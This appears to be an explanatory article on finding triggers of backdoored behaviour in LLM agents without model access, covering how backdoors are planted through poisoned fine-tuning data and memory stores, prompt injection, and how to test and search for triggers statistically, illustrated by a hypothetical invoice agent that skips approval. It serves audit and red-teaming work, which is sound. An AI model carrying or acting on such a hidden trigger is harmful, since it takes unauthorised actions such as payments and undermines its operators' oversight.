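# Finding the Triggers of Targeted Behaviour in LLM Agents Without Access to the Model

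## What a trigger is, and what extracting one means

In large language model (LLM) security, a trigger is a feature of the input that makes a particular unintended behaviour much more likely. It is often a word or phrase, but it can also be a circumstance, such as the language of a request. Without the trigger, the system does what its owner expects, so ordinary testing tends to miss the problem. Extracting a trigger means identifying which features of the input cause the behaviour.

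Finding triggers is most urgent for agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop. It reads instructions, observations and stored memory, and acts through tools such as a mail client, a browser or a payment system. A trigger may therefore cause an agent to delete files or send money, rather than just produce bad text as a chatbot would. People looking for the trigger can often only send the agent inputs and observe its outputs.

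### The agent loop and the action path

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, write the loop as two operations that repeat. At step $i$ the model produces a thought together with an action, $ta_i$, and the environment returns an observation, $o_i$:

$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\, ta_{<i},\, o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

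Here $q$ is the user's request, $\theta$ is the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and the subscript $<i$ means "from all earlier steps". The symbol $\sim$ means that the model draws its next thought and action from a probability distribution, so the same request can lead to different actions on another run. That distribution depends on everything to the right of the bar, which includes all that the agent has already done or read, so a line of text that enters at the second step can still affect the ninth.

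*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this persistence by dividing the agent's loop into planning, memory and tool use, and logging what each stage writes back into the agent's working context. With a GPT-based model, triggers introduced at the planning stage persisted across later steps in about 44% of attacks, compared with 60% for the tool stage and 78% for memory.

A hypothetical agent pays invoices that arrive by email. It opens the attachment, looks up the purchase order, compares the amounts, asks an employee for approval and then pays. This sequence of reasoning steps and tool calls is its action path. But whenever the invoice's note field contains a certain phrase, the agent pays without asking for approval. Paying without approval is the targeted behaviour, the particular unintended action whose cause someone wants to find, and the phrase is the trigger.

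The outcome of such a run can look normal. The supplier may receive exactly the sum on the purchase order. Yang and colleagues put attacks that change the intermediate steps but leave the final answer correct in a separate category. Their example is an agent that always calls one particular translation tool and still translates properly. Anyone who compares only final answers will miss this kind of trigger.

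### A condition with two branches

The usual formal definition is short. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, apply it to "sleeper agents", language models that have learned to behave normally until a trigger appears:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the model gives output $y$ for input $x$. The outputs follow a target distribution $p^t$ if the trigger $T$ occurs somewhere in $x$, and the baseline distribution $p^b$ otherwise. In both cases, the rest of the input can still affect the output. For example, when the phrase is in the note, the invoice agent still reads the amount and the payee from the same document, but it no longer asks first.

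An agent's trigger can depend on more than the current input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) keeps the two branches but makes the condition a function $T(x, e, m, h)$, equal to 1 or 0. Its arguments are the current conversation, the state of the environment (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), persistent memory or configuration, and the harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its tools, credentials and approval rules. Matsuoka concludes that tests of a model in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside a different harness. For example, if the invoice agent's switch depends on both the phrase and the presence of a payment tool, typing the phrase into a bare chat interface will not activate it.

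$T$ need not be a single string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to who is speaking, cites earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, and other work in which it was the act of fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data).

The formula describes an ideal switch, and two rates measure how closely a real agent approximates it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate as the probability of the targeted behaviour when the trigger is present, and the false trigger rate as its probability when the trigger is absent. Deliberately built triggers can come close to this ideal. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) planted triggers in three open models on three agent tasks and measured success rates between 85% and 100% with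 the trigger and 0% without it. They wanted a clean switch and poisoned half of the fine-tuning data to get one. A sensitivity that arose by accident has had no such engineering, so there is little reason to expect it to be as close to the ideal.

A trigger also differs from the hidden rule it activates. Matsuoka points out that a trigger may do nothing in a system that lacks the rule. The phrase in the invoice note is harmless text to any agent without that rule, so nobody can recognise a trigger by studying the words alone.

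### Where the sensitivity comes from

The best-studied origin is poisoned training data. A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned in training, that ties a trigger to a targeted behaviour. Wang and colleagues created backdoors by taking ordinary records of an agent at work, inserting the trigger into the instructions or the web page, and adding a covert operation to the agent's recorded reply. They then fine-tuned a model on a mixture of altered and unaltered records, so that it learned to do the ordinary task and to add the covert operation when the trigger appeared. An attacker can publish the weights of such a model for others to build on. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, further fine-tuning on clean data did little to remove the rule. The person who trains the model may not intend the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues also consider cases where an adversary has seeded web documents, or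 where a well-meaning user includes poisoned data without knowing it.

An attacker can also plant a trigger without changing the model's weights. Many agents keep a store of past requests and solutions. The agent converts each new request into a vector, retrieves the stored entries with the closest vectors, and uses them as examples to follow. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) added a few entries to such stores, each pairing a request that contained the trigger with a harmful action. The trigger was chosen so that the vector of any request containing it would be far from those of ordinary requests and close to those of the poisoned entries. Across a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare agent, the poisoned entries came up in 82% of retrievals and the full attack succeeded 63% of the time, with fewer than one entry in a thousand poisoned. The second figure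 is lower because the model did not always follow the harmful example.

*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) describes closely related attacks on customised models, in which the vendor of the customisation writes the rule into the prompt as a plain if-then instruction that precedes every request.

Matsuoka notes that different kinds of implant, such as a rule in the weights or a rule in memory, can all produce the same record of tool calls but require different evidence and different repairs. For example, replacing the model would not remove a rule stored in memory, and poisoned weights would remain after a memory wipe.

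A model may also have sensitivities that nobody planted. Microsoft, in its announcement of the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built, says that "benign failures" as well as malicious acts could give a model backdoor-like behaviour, normal in most cases and different under specific conditions. The announcement gives no measured case, so the possibility is thinly documented, but it is easy to see how it might happen. If the past invoices used to train the agent came partly from long-standing suppliers whose bills needed no approval, and those suppliers tended to use the same phrase in their notes, the model could learn the phrase as a sign that approval was unnecessary.

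Unmodified agents have another, similar weakness. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes AdvWeb, an attack that hides adversarial text in a web page so that a browsing agent buys stock in a different company from the one its user named. Matsuoka distinguishes such prompt injection from backdoors because the injected text supplies the malicious policy at run time. For example, an invoice note that orders the agent to skip approval is an injection. If a note with wording unrelated to approval has the same effect, that suggests a rule or an association already in the system, and the cause is much harder to guess.

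### Where the trigger sits

A trigger can appear somewhere other than where the rule is stored. In *AgentPoison*, the rule is stored in memory and the trigger arrives in the user's request.

In the simplest case, the trigger is in the request, and whoever types the request sets it off. Wang and colleagues call this an active attack. In what they call a passive attack, the trigger is in the environment, for instance inside a web page, and reaches the model only when a tool returns it as an observation. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction with a shopping agent. In one version the trigger is the kind of product the customer asks for, and in the other it is a certain brand appearing in the search results. Ordinary customers set off both without knowing it. The invoice phrase is a trigger in an observation, because the agent reads it only after opening the attachment.

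Triggers can also sit in text that no user sees. Huang and colleagues include the system context (the standing instructions and background details that the operator supplies) among the places a trigger can appear, along with the request and the state of the environment. Their triggers range from place names and blocks of network addresses to the language or formality of the text. The invoice agent's trigger phrase could likewise sit in a stored supplier record that the agent loads with every bill from that supplier. *AGENTQ* (2026), a paper on backdoors that appear when someone compresses a model's weights, lists the agent's own reasoning steps as another place where earlier work has put triggers.

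Where a trigger is located determines how much of it the person searching can test. For example, a supplier can change the note on an invoice but not the agent's system prompt. If the trigger depends on both, experiments that vary only the note will give inconsistent results, and the supplier won't be able to see why.

### What the searcher can see

Black-box access means being able to send a model inputs and see its outputs, but not its weights, gradients or activations. White-box access means having the weights, which are enough to compute the gradients and activations. Gradients show how a small change in the input would change the output, and activations are the intermediate values the model computes between input and output. Some levels of access fall between black-box and white-box.

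The distinction determines which methods are available. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner examines how the model distributes its attention over the words of the input, and Microsoft states that the scanner does not work on models that can be accessed only through an interface.

Calling a whole agent white-box or black-box can mislead, because an attack may need different access to different parts of it. Chen and colleagues did not need to control the language model's training, but they needed to write to the memory store and assumed white-box access to the component that turns text into vectors. Feng and colleagues class that attack as white-box, and count only two of the seven attacks they compare, BadChain and AdvAgent, as black-box. Their labels describe the access needed to mount an attack, and someone who later tries to find the trigger may have far less.

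### Extraction and its neighbours

Extracting a trigger means starting from a known or suspected behaviour and trying to identify which part of the input causes it. Much published work on triggers does something else.

Much of the work on triggers constructs new ones. Chen and colleagues began with a string relevant to the agent's task and replaced its tokens (the word fragments a model reads) one at a time. They kept changes that drew triggered requests closer together in vector space and further from normal ones, provided that the text stayed readable and the harmful action stayed likely. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) cites TrojLLM as a system that optimises universal triggers against models behind a black-box interface. In these cases the attacker chooses the trigger, so nobody has to discover why the agent already misbehaves. Constructing and extracting triggers still involve overlapping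 search procedures. The distinction is also less clear for a sensitivity that no one planted, because optimising a string then also finds something the model already responded to.

*Stop Fixating on Prompts* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Trigger Extraction" more loosely, for a stage of its attack that ranks the words of an ordinary request by their effect on the output.

Detection establishes only whether a backdoor exists. An accountant who compares the payment ledger with the approval log and finds eleven payments that no one approved has detected a fault in the invoice agent, but doesn't know which words caused it. Bullwinkel and colleagues ask first whether a model contains a backdoor and then, if it does, what the trigger is. The second task is called trigger inversion, which means reconstructing an unknown planted trigger by searching for inputs that produce its effect.

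Removing a backdoor may require neither answer. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a known backdoor into a model that already held an unknown one, planning to then train the known one away and remove the unknown one with it. The first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors over 115 experiments. The experiments all used one open model with eight billion parameters, and the method requires access to the weights, which a customer who rents an agent through an interface does not have.

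The remaining source of confusion is ATLAS, a public list of techniques for attacking AI systems maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE's *Activation Triggers* covers an adversary who discovers what activates an agent, such as keywords, incoming emails, newly added documents or other workflow events. Most of these are events that start the agent running. The invoice agent's activation trigger is the arrival of an email, which happens with every invoice, including the thousands that the agent handles correctly. The phrase in the note instead changes what the agent does once it is running. One attack can use both, since someone who knows that an email starts the agent can deliver the phrase from outside the company. A companion entry, MITRE's *Triggered*, uses the word in a further sense, for a prompt injection that stays dormant in the victim's environment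 until a user's action or some event activates it.

### Who searches

Whoever planted a trigger already knows it, so the people searching for it are others: an attacker who suspects that a widely used agent has a weakness, a red team (specialists whom an organisation hires to attack its own systems), or an auditor who must decide whether a purchased agent is fit to handle payments. Whatever their purpose, they follow largely the same procedure. They vary the input, run the agent, record the action path, and compare the runs that showed the targeted behaviour with those that did not.

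An attacker usually has a behaviour in mind, such as payment without approval, and can stop at the first input that produces it. An auditor may not know what to look for, and Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that both the trigger and the behaviour are unknown. The auditor also learns little from a search that finds nothing, because the possible conditions multiply when documents, tools, permissions and earlier turns of a conversation can all be part of the trigger. For this reason, Matsuoka doubts that exhaustive black-box testing is feasible.

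Because the methods are shared, other people can use them to find the same trigger. Matsuoka describes a case in which one party distributes a model with a hidden rule, and an unconnected party later discovers or obtains the trigger and uses it. A company that learns of the phrase in its invoice notes and keeps quiet about it without changing the agent is relying on nobody else running the same search.

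## When a feature counts as a reliable trigger

Suppose the invoice agent pays a bill without asking for approval, and the note on the bill contains the suspect phrase. This is weak evidence that the phrase is a trigger, because the agent might occasionally skip approval on any invoice. Judging the phrase requires both the attack success rate, which is how often the agent skips approval when the phrase is present, and the false trigger rate, which is how often it does so when the phrase is absent. If these rates are 90% and 5%, the phrase is a strong trigger. If both are 90%, the phrase has no effect and something else is causing the agent to skip approval.

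### Changing the input

The company's payment records can't supply these two rates on their own. Perhaps the phrase appears mostly on bills from long-standing suppliers, and the agent is really responding to the suppliers' names. The phrase and the skipped approvals would then occur together in the records, although deleting the phrase would change nothing. To find out, the searcher has to edit the phrase in and out of the same invoices and leave everything else alone. In the notation of causal inference, with $B$ for the targeted behaviour and $T$ for the phrase, the rates are

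$$\text{ASR} = P(B \mid do(T \text{ present})), \qquad \text{FTR} = P(B \mid do(T \text{ absent}))$$

where $do$ means that the experimenter set the condition instead of waiting for it to occur.

Adding the phrase to ordinary invoices tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and removing it from invoices on which the agent skipped approval tests whether it was necessary. Sufficiency and necessity are both matters of degree, and the results hold only for the invoices, tools and settings tested. Necessity is especially easy to overstate, because a low false trigger rate means only that other causes are rare among the test invoices. A quite different, untested phrase could have the same effect.

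Part of a known trigger may be enough to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random fragments of a planted trigger, ranging from none of its tokens to all of them, with 100 samples of each length, on prompts the models had not seen. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. A Llama model with eight billion parameters often responded to fragments of three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger with fragments.

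### What twenty runs can support

Say the searcher runs the agent 20 times with the phrase and 20 times without it. The agent skips approval in 18 of the first set and 1 of the second. The observed rates are 90% and 5%, but another 40 runs would probably give slightly different ones. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. For small samples a common choice is the Wilson interval, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of runs, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence:

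$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives an upper limit of 103% for 18 out of 20. Wilson's formula gives a range of about 70% to 97% with the phrase and 1% to 24% without it.

These intervals are far apart, so the searcher can fairly claim that adding the phrase makes the agent much more likely to skip approval. The data don't establish that the phrase works nine times in ten, since a rate of 70% also fits them. The false trigger rate is even less certain in practical terms. A company that processes 1,000 ordinary invoices a month could have anywhere from 10 to 240 unapproved payments.

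*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with nearly the same design. The agent received an injected instruction in the output of one of its tools, with 20 trials for each position in the sequence of tool calls. When the instruction came with the first tool's output, the agent followed it in 12 of the 20 trials (interval 39% to 78%). In 20 trials without an injection it never took the attacker's action, but the interval for that rate extends to 16%. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 380 runs without a false trigger. The agent followed the instruction in 4 trials at the second position and 2 at the third, and the intervals overlap too much to show a difference between these two positions.

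The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and they may not be. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report Anthropic published with the model in July 2026), an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. Of the 2,800 attempts, 15 (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. Treating the attempts as independent gives an interval of 0.3% to 0.9%. Counting scenarios instead gives 1 out of 14 and a much wider interval, from 1% to 31%. Similarly, twenty runs on one invoice show how the agent handles that invoice but give little evidence about how it would handle another.

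### Twelve thousand candidates

The invoice calculation assumed that the searcher already had one phrase in mind. A real search may start with every short phrase in a year's worth of invoice notes, which might come to 12,000 candidates. Suppose none of them has any effect, the agent skips approval in 5% of runs whatever the note contains, and the searcher gives each candidate five runs. The probability that a useless candidate "fires" at least three times is

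$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}(0.05)^j(0.95)^{5-j} \approx 0.00116$$

This probability is tiny for any one candidate, but testing 12,000 candidates produces about 14 false discoveries. Each has an apparent success rate of 60% or more, so a searcher who reports only the best of them will present a chance result as a strong trigger.

The number 14 depends heavily on the false trigger rate, so it is worth measuring that rate before starting. Across the interval from the 20 invoice runs, the same search would produce anywhere from fewer than one to more than a thousand false discoveries on average.

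Keeping only candidates that fire five times out of five excludes almost all useless ones, but it also excludes 41% of real triggers that work nine times in ten. It is more efficient to keep the looser threshold of three out of five and then retest the survivors. Running 14 survivors 20 times each adds 280 runs to the 60,000 in the first pass, and a useless phrase has only about a 0.3% chance of firing five or more times in those 20. The final estimate must use only the new runs, because candidates were selected for their results in the original five, and including those would bias the estimate upward. Retesting does not recover weak triggers that the first pass missed. A phrase that works 40% of the time fails the three-out-of-five test about two times in three.

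Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, built a separate verification stage for much the same reason. Their search for planted triggers also picked up harmless sequences to which the model gave unusually high probability. To weed these out, they tried each candidate with $P$ small alterations in $C$ contexts and computed an activation fraction:

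$$\text{activation fraction} = \frac{\text{count of the most frequent response}}{P \times C}$$

They then took the highest fraction among the candidates as the probability that the model contained a backdoor. But the fractions are noisy, so the highest tends to rise with the number of candidates, and two models' probabilities are comparable only if both searches tested about the same number.

### Near misses and new invoices

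Fresh runs can show that an effect is real without showing what causes it. The invoice phrase might work because of one word, because it makes the note longer, or because it mentions a supplier's history. To separate these possibilities, the searcher can use near-miss controls, which are inputs that differ from the candidate in one respect. The searcher could swap one word, change the punctuation, replace the phrase with a neutral one of the same length, or move the phrase from the note to the user's request. If the neutral phrase works just as well, the original wording wasn't the trigger.

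Contestants looking for planted triggers in models released by the trading firm Jane Street ran into this problem. In *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, tushardahiya reports that many plausible candidates disappeared after one such detail changed.

Near misses can also mislead. A backdoor may tolerate small changes, so a searcher shouldn't discard a phrase just because a close variant also works. Bhasin and colleagues relied on this tolerance, expecting a real planted trigger to survive changes of case and added punctuation, and a false one to fail. They are less consistent about larger changes, such as adding an innocuous instruction after the candidate. They predict in one passage that planted triggers will survive these changes, and in another that they will break. Comparing the variants that work with the ones that fail shows roughly which changes the trigger tolerates.

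The searcher also needs tasks that played no part in the search. A phrase selected on 50 invoices may depend on something those invoices share, such as a currency or a page layout, so the final test should use other invoices, chosen in advance. The coding evaluation in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reused its tasks. The security firm Gray Swan trained an attacking system on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then tested it on the same 40 scenarios against newer ones. Anthropic calls this threat model "deliberately permissive". Reusing the scenarios is a reasonable way to look for a worst case, but the result doesn't estimate how often the attacks would work on unfamiliar tasks.

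### Where in the run to score success

A reader can judge from a chatbot's text whether it shows the targeted behaviour, but an agent's run has many points at which a trigger could be said to have worked. For an agent with a memory store, a researcher could count a success when the agent retrieves the poisoned entry, when it takes the harmful action, or when a human reviewer judges the outcome harmful. Chen and colleagues' memory attack succeeded more often at retrieval than at causing the harmful action. Mao and colleagues report three success measures for their memory attack.

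Later steps generally happen less often because they depend on earlier ones. Suppose the phrase has to get the agent to retrieve an old example that lacks an approval step, skip approval as the example does, and then complete the payment. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the steps are independent, all three succeed in only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of runs. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere from 70%, if the failures all fall in different runs, to 90%, if they fall in the same runs. The searcher can avoid assuming independence by measuring each step's success rate only among runs that completed the earlier steps, then multiplying those rates.

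How often an attack succeeds also depends on the harmful outcome it aims for. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, separates attacks that only affect the agent's answer from attacks that change something in an application. After repeated revisions, the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 on 41% of the answer-only tasks but on only 8% of the tasks that involved changing an application. Skipping approval on a payment belongs to the second group, so an overall rate would overstate the model's vulnerability to such attacks.

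A failure can also mean that the agent never saw the trigger. In the tool-injection experiment, the attack never succeeded from the fourth or fifth position, but according to the paper, only the first three fall within the agent's usual sequence of calls. The agent may have finished before reaching the text. Anthropic avoided this ambiguity in its browser tests by selecting environments in which the agent always views the attack.

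Finally, scoring can vary because many evaluations use another language model as the judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, reran the judge three times on identical recordings of agents' runs. The measured success rate had a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. Full reruns of the agents gave similar figures of 1.21 and 0.70. These figures are rough, with only three repeats, but they suggest that much of the apparent variation in an agent could come from its judge. A missing approval is easier to score because a simple program can check the log for it.

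### The same agent on the same invoice

Identical inputs can produce different runs for reasons other than random sampling. *STALE* (2026), a study of how agents handle outdated memories, also lists how a provider's servers group requests and differences between the endpoints that serve a model, neither of which the searcher can control. The agent's environment can also vary, for example when a web page changes or a search returns its results in a different order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) removes this source of variation by giving agents ten deterministic simulated tools, so any remaining differences between runs of its 19 tasks come from the model.

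Average scores are often fairly stable. *STALE* queried each model five times on the same 20 cases of each type, and the standard deviation of overall accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points. But a trigger search usually looks at one behaviour on a few tasks, where scores can vary much more between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, includes an expense reimbursement task. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on it in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, while Doubao scored 0.10 all three times. The paper attributes the variation to small early differences that compound over a long task. If the searcher had added a candidate phrase before Gemini's third run, the phrase would have seemed to raise the score from 0.10 to 0.70.

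*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation coefficient, which compares the variance between tasks with the variance between repeated runs of the same task:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

On two agent benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES, the stability of results varied significantly with task difficulty and model capability. The coefficient is useful for planning a trigger test. If it is close to 1, rerunning the same invoice mostly repeats the same result, so the searcher should use the runs to test more invoices. If it is close to 0, each invoice needs many runs to give a reliable result.

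Some runs never finish. *ARIA* (2026), an agent that tests the software in car dashboards, ran six scenarios five times each. Three scenarios gave the same outcome every time, and 25 of the 30 runs matched the most common outcome for their scenario. Most of the disagreement came from runs that stopped with an error before reaching a verdict. For the invoice agent, a crash before payment doesn't show whether it would have asked for approval. If five extra runs with the phrase had crashed, the success rate would be 18 out of 20 without the crashed runs or 18 out of 25 with them, so the report of the experiment has to state whether they were counted.

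An unnoticed change in the setup can look like an effect of the input. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used the model's extended reasoning because a default setting in the interface had changed. Alternating runs with and without the phrase, rather than doing all of one kind first, at least spreads such a change over both groups.

### More attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

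$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

In real tests, the success rate often grows more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on a Gray Swan benchmark, since retired, in which attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that attacks on a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th, while 200 attempts in a coding environment all failed.

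| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, computer use (Anthropic, July) | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |
| Fable 5.1, coding (Anthropic, September) | 9.26% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78% (31 of 40 scenarios) |
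| Opus 5, newer benchmark (Anthropic, September) | 0.4% | 15 | about 6% | 4.8% |

The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. A few easy ones supply most of the successes, while hundreds of attempts fail on others, so an average rate per attempt describes neither group well. The averages also depend on which scenarios are in the test. In July, Anthropic reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 on the newer benchmark. The figure was 4.8% by September, when Gray Swan had extended the benchmark from 28 scenarios to 37 and the test included some of Anthropic's blocking classifiers.

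Attempts become more effective when the attacker learns from each failure. *BrowseSafe++* started with fixed injections that succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against any of seven agents, then allowed up to 64 attempts per task, with the text revised along the way. Success rose to 31% against Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) instead reports the share of scenarios in which the first $k$ adaptive attempts all fail.

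Such results measure how well a whole search works and are much weaker evidence about the text it ends with. The *BrowseSafe++* search stops at the first success, so its final text has worked in one run out of one, which gives a Wilson interval of 21% to 100%. Someone who wants a reliable trigger would still have to run that text again. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and scheduling problems, reports both whether an agent succeeds in at least one of three runs and whether it succeeds in all three. A trigger that works half the time would pass the first test 88% of the time and the second 13% of the time. A thief may need only one success, but an auditor who has to demonstrate the fault to the agent's developer will want something closer to the second test.

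A fair comparison gives each method the same number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a paper on attacks that get chatbots to answer forbidden requests, describes a comparison in which one method asked for a single answer while another ran five searches of up to five rewrites each. A follow-up experiment limited both to five candidate responses. The paper also reports sending the same 50 requests to one model 100 times each, without rewording them, to examine the effect of asking again.

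The invoice agent needs the same control. With a false trigger rate of 5%, a supplier who submits an ordinary invoice 14 times has a better than even chance of getting it paid without approval at least once. If the supplier adds a new phrase each time, whichever phrase was on the paid invoice will look like a trigger.

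## Searching without access to the model's internals

The searches so far have started from either one suspect phrase or the 12,000 phrases in a year of invoice notes. An auditor who only suspects that an agent has a backdoor has neither. The trigger could be any short string, including one that has never appeared on an invoice, and the auditor has to find it by sending inputs and watching what the agent does. Whether this is feasible depends mostly on how much the auditor learns from each test.

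### Grades of black-box access

In the strictest form of black-box access, the searcher sees only the model's text. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) uses this setting. Each test of the invoice agent then shows only whether it asked for approval, so the searcher must repeat the test to estimate how often it asks.

Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token. Suppose a payment call always starts with the same token, and one correct word in the invoice note raises that token's probability from 0.1% to 0.4%. The searcher would need more than a thousand runs to notice the change reliably from text alone, but log-probabilities would show it with one query before adding the word and one after. However, each probability applies to a single step and depends on everything the agent has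 read and written up to that point. An agent that reasons at length before acting will have a different history on every run, so the searcher has to replay one fixed history or average over many histories.

A searcher who can see the agent's tool calls can measure partial progress. For example, a phrase might make the agent skip the comparison with the purchase order but still ask for approval. A test of the final outcome alone would count this phrase as a failure, but it may be worth refining.

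A searcher with write access to the agent's memory can also change what is stored there. An auditor can edit the stored supplier records to test whether one of them contains the trigger. An attacker can plant an example in memory and check which requests retrieve it.

Finally, a searcher may have a surrogate model, which they control and use in place of the target. They can read its gradients and activations, but these belong to a different model, so the searcher still needs to test any candidate trigger on the real agent.

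Papers use the term "black-box" for several levels of access. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) gives its black-box attacker the complete vector that an embedding model, which converts text into vectors, computes for any text. *SPECTRE* (Pham and Le, 2025) describes its setting as "strict black-box" but defines the loss for half of its search in terms of output probabilities. Both attackers can learn more from a query than someone typing into a chat window can, so their success is weak evidence of how well text-only search works.

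### Why the search looks hopeless

The case against black-box search starts with a count. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, put the number of possible triggers of $k$ tokens at about $30{,}000^k$. For three tokens, this is

$$30{,}000^3 = 2.7 \times 10^{13}$$

Testing them all at 1,000 queries a second would take over 800 years.

A large number of possible triggers doesn't by itself make a search infeasible. A lock with three dials of 30,000 positions each could take 27 trillion attempts to open if it gives no sign until all three dials are right, but at most 90,000 if each dial clicks at its correct position. The pessimistic argument therefore depends on a second premise, that a partly correct trigger produces no more of the targeted behaviour than a wrong one. If each correct token raised the rate of that behaviour on its own, the searcher could find the tokens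 one at a time.

| Trigger length | All combinations | Time at 1,000 a second | One token at a time | Time at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30 seconds | 30,000 | 30 seconds |
| 2 | 900 million | 10 days | 60,000 | 1 minute |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 856 years | 90,000 | 1.5 minutes |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²² | 770 billion years | 150,000 | 2.5 minutes |

The third premise is that tests are noisy and each one uses queries. The table allows one query per candidate, but a real agent needs several runs, and how many depends on how much a correct token changes the rate of the behaviour. If one token raises the rate of skipped approvals from 5% to 50%, the searcher can run each candidate five times and keep those that lead to at least two skipped approvals. This catches the right token about 80% of the time and leaves about 700 false alarms to retest. If the token only raises the rate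 from 5% to 10%, the searcher needs roughly 150 runs per candidate for a similar chance of catching it, or 4.5 million runs for one position. With a hundred agents in parallel and a minute per run, the easier search takes about a day and the harder one about a month.

Searching with a faint signal is therefore expensive, but a well-funded searcher can still afford it. Without any signal from partial matches, the search goes back to 27 trillion candidates, so the argument depends on its second premise.

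### Do near misses look like failures?

Li and colleagues found that part of a trigger phrase can give a strong signal on its own. They fine-tuned five copies of a language model, FLAN-T5 small, on poisoned film reviews, so that a three-token phrase made the model label negative reviews as positive. Their search scored every token on its own, kept the best 20, extended each with other tokens in every order, and repeated this until the phrases were three tokens long. In all five models, one token of the true phrase ranked among the top five single tokens. They list three-token results for two of the models, and the complete phrase ranked first in one and second in the other.

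With 30,000 tokens, this procedure scores at most about 4.8 million sequences. But it needs more than black-box access, because it compares the model's internal activations to rank naturally positive words lower, as well as using the model's probabilities for the two labels. Li and colleagues had also already used the original, unpoisoned model to remove some of those words. An interface could return the label probabilities, but a customer wouldn't have the activations and usually wouldn't have a clean copy of the model. The target was also a two-way label, which is much easier to score than an agent's long sequence of actions.

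An attacker can make the second premise true by training for it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, built backdoors that activate only when the input contains every string in a secret set of up to ten. The harmless training examples included inputs with some of the strings but not all, so the models learned to ignore partial matches. Larger sets needed more training examples. Someone searching with only the model's text output would see almost no sign of the backdoor until the input contained every string.

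Even these models seem to retain some internal trace of partial matches. Kaneko ran PICCOLO, an existing search method that uses gradients, on the backdoored models. The strings it proposed led to enough triggered examples for a second model to learn the rule. This worked reliably for sets of up to eight strings, but most attempts failed at ten. PICCOLO requires the model's weights, so a customer with only an interface can't use it.

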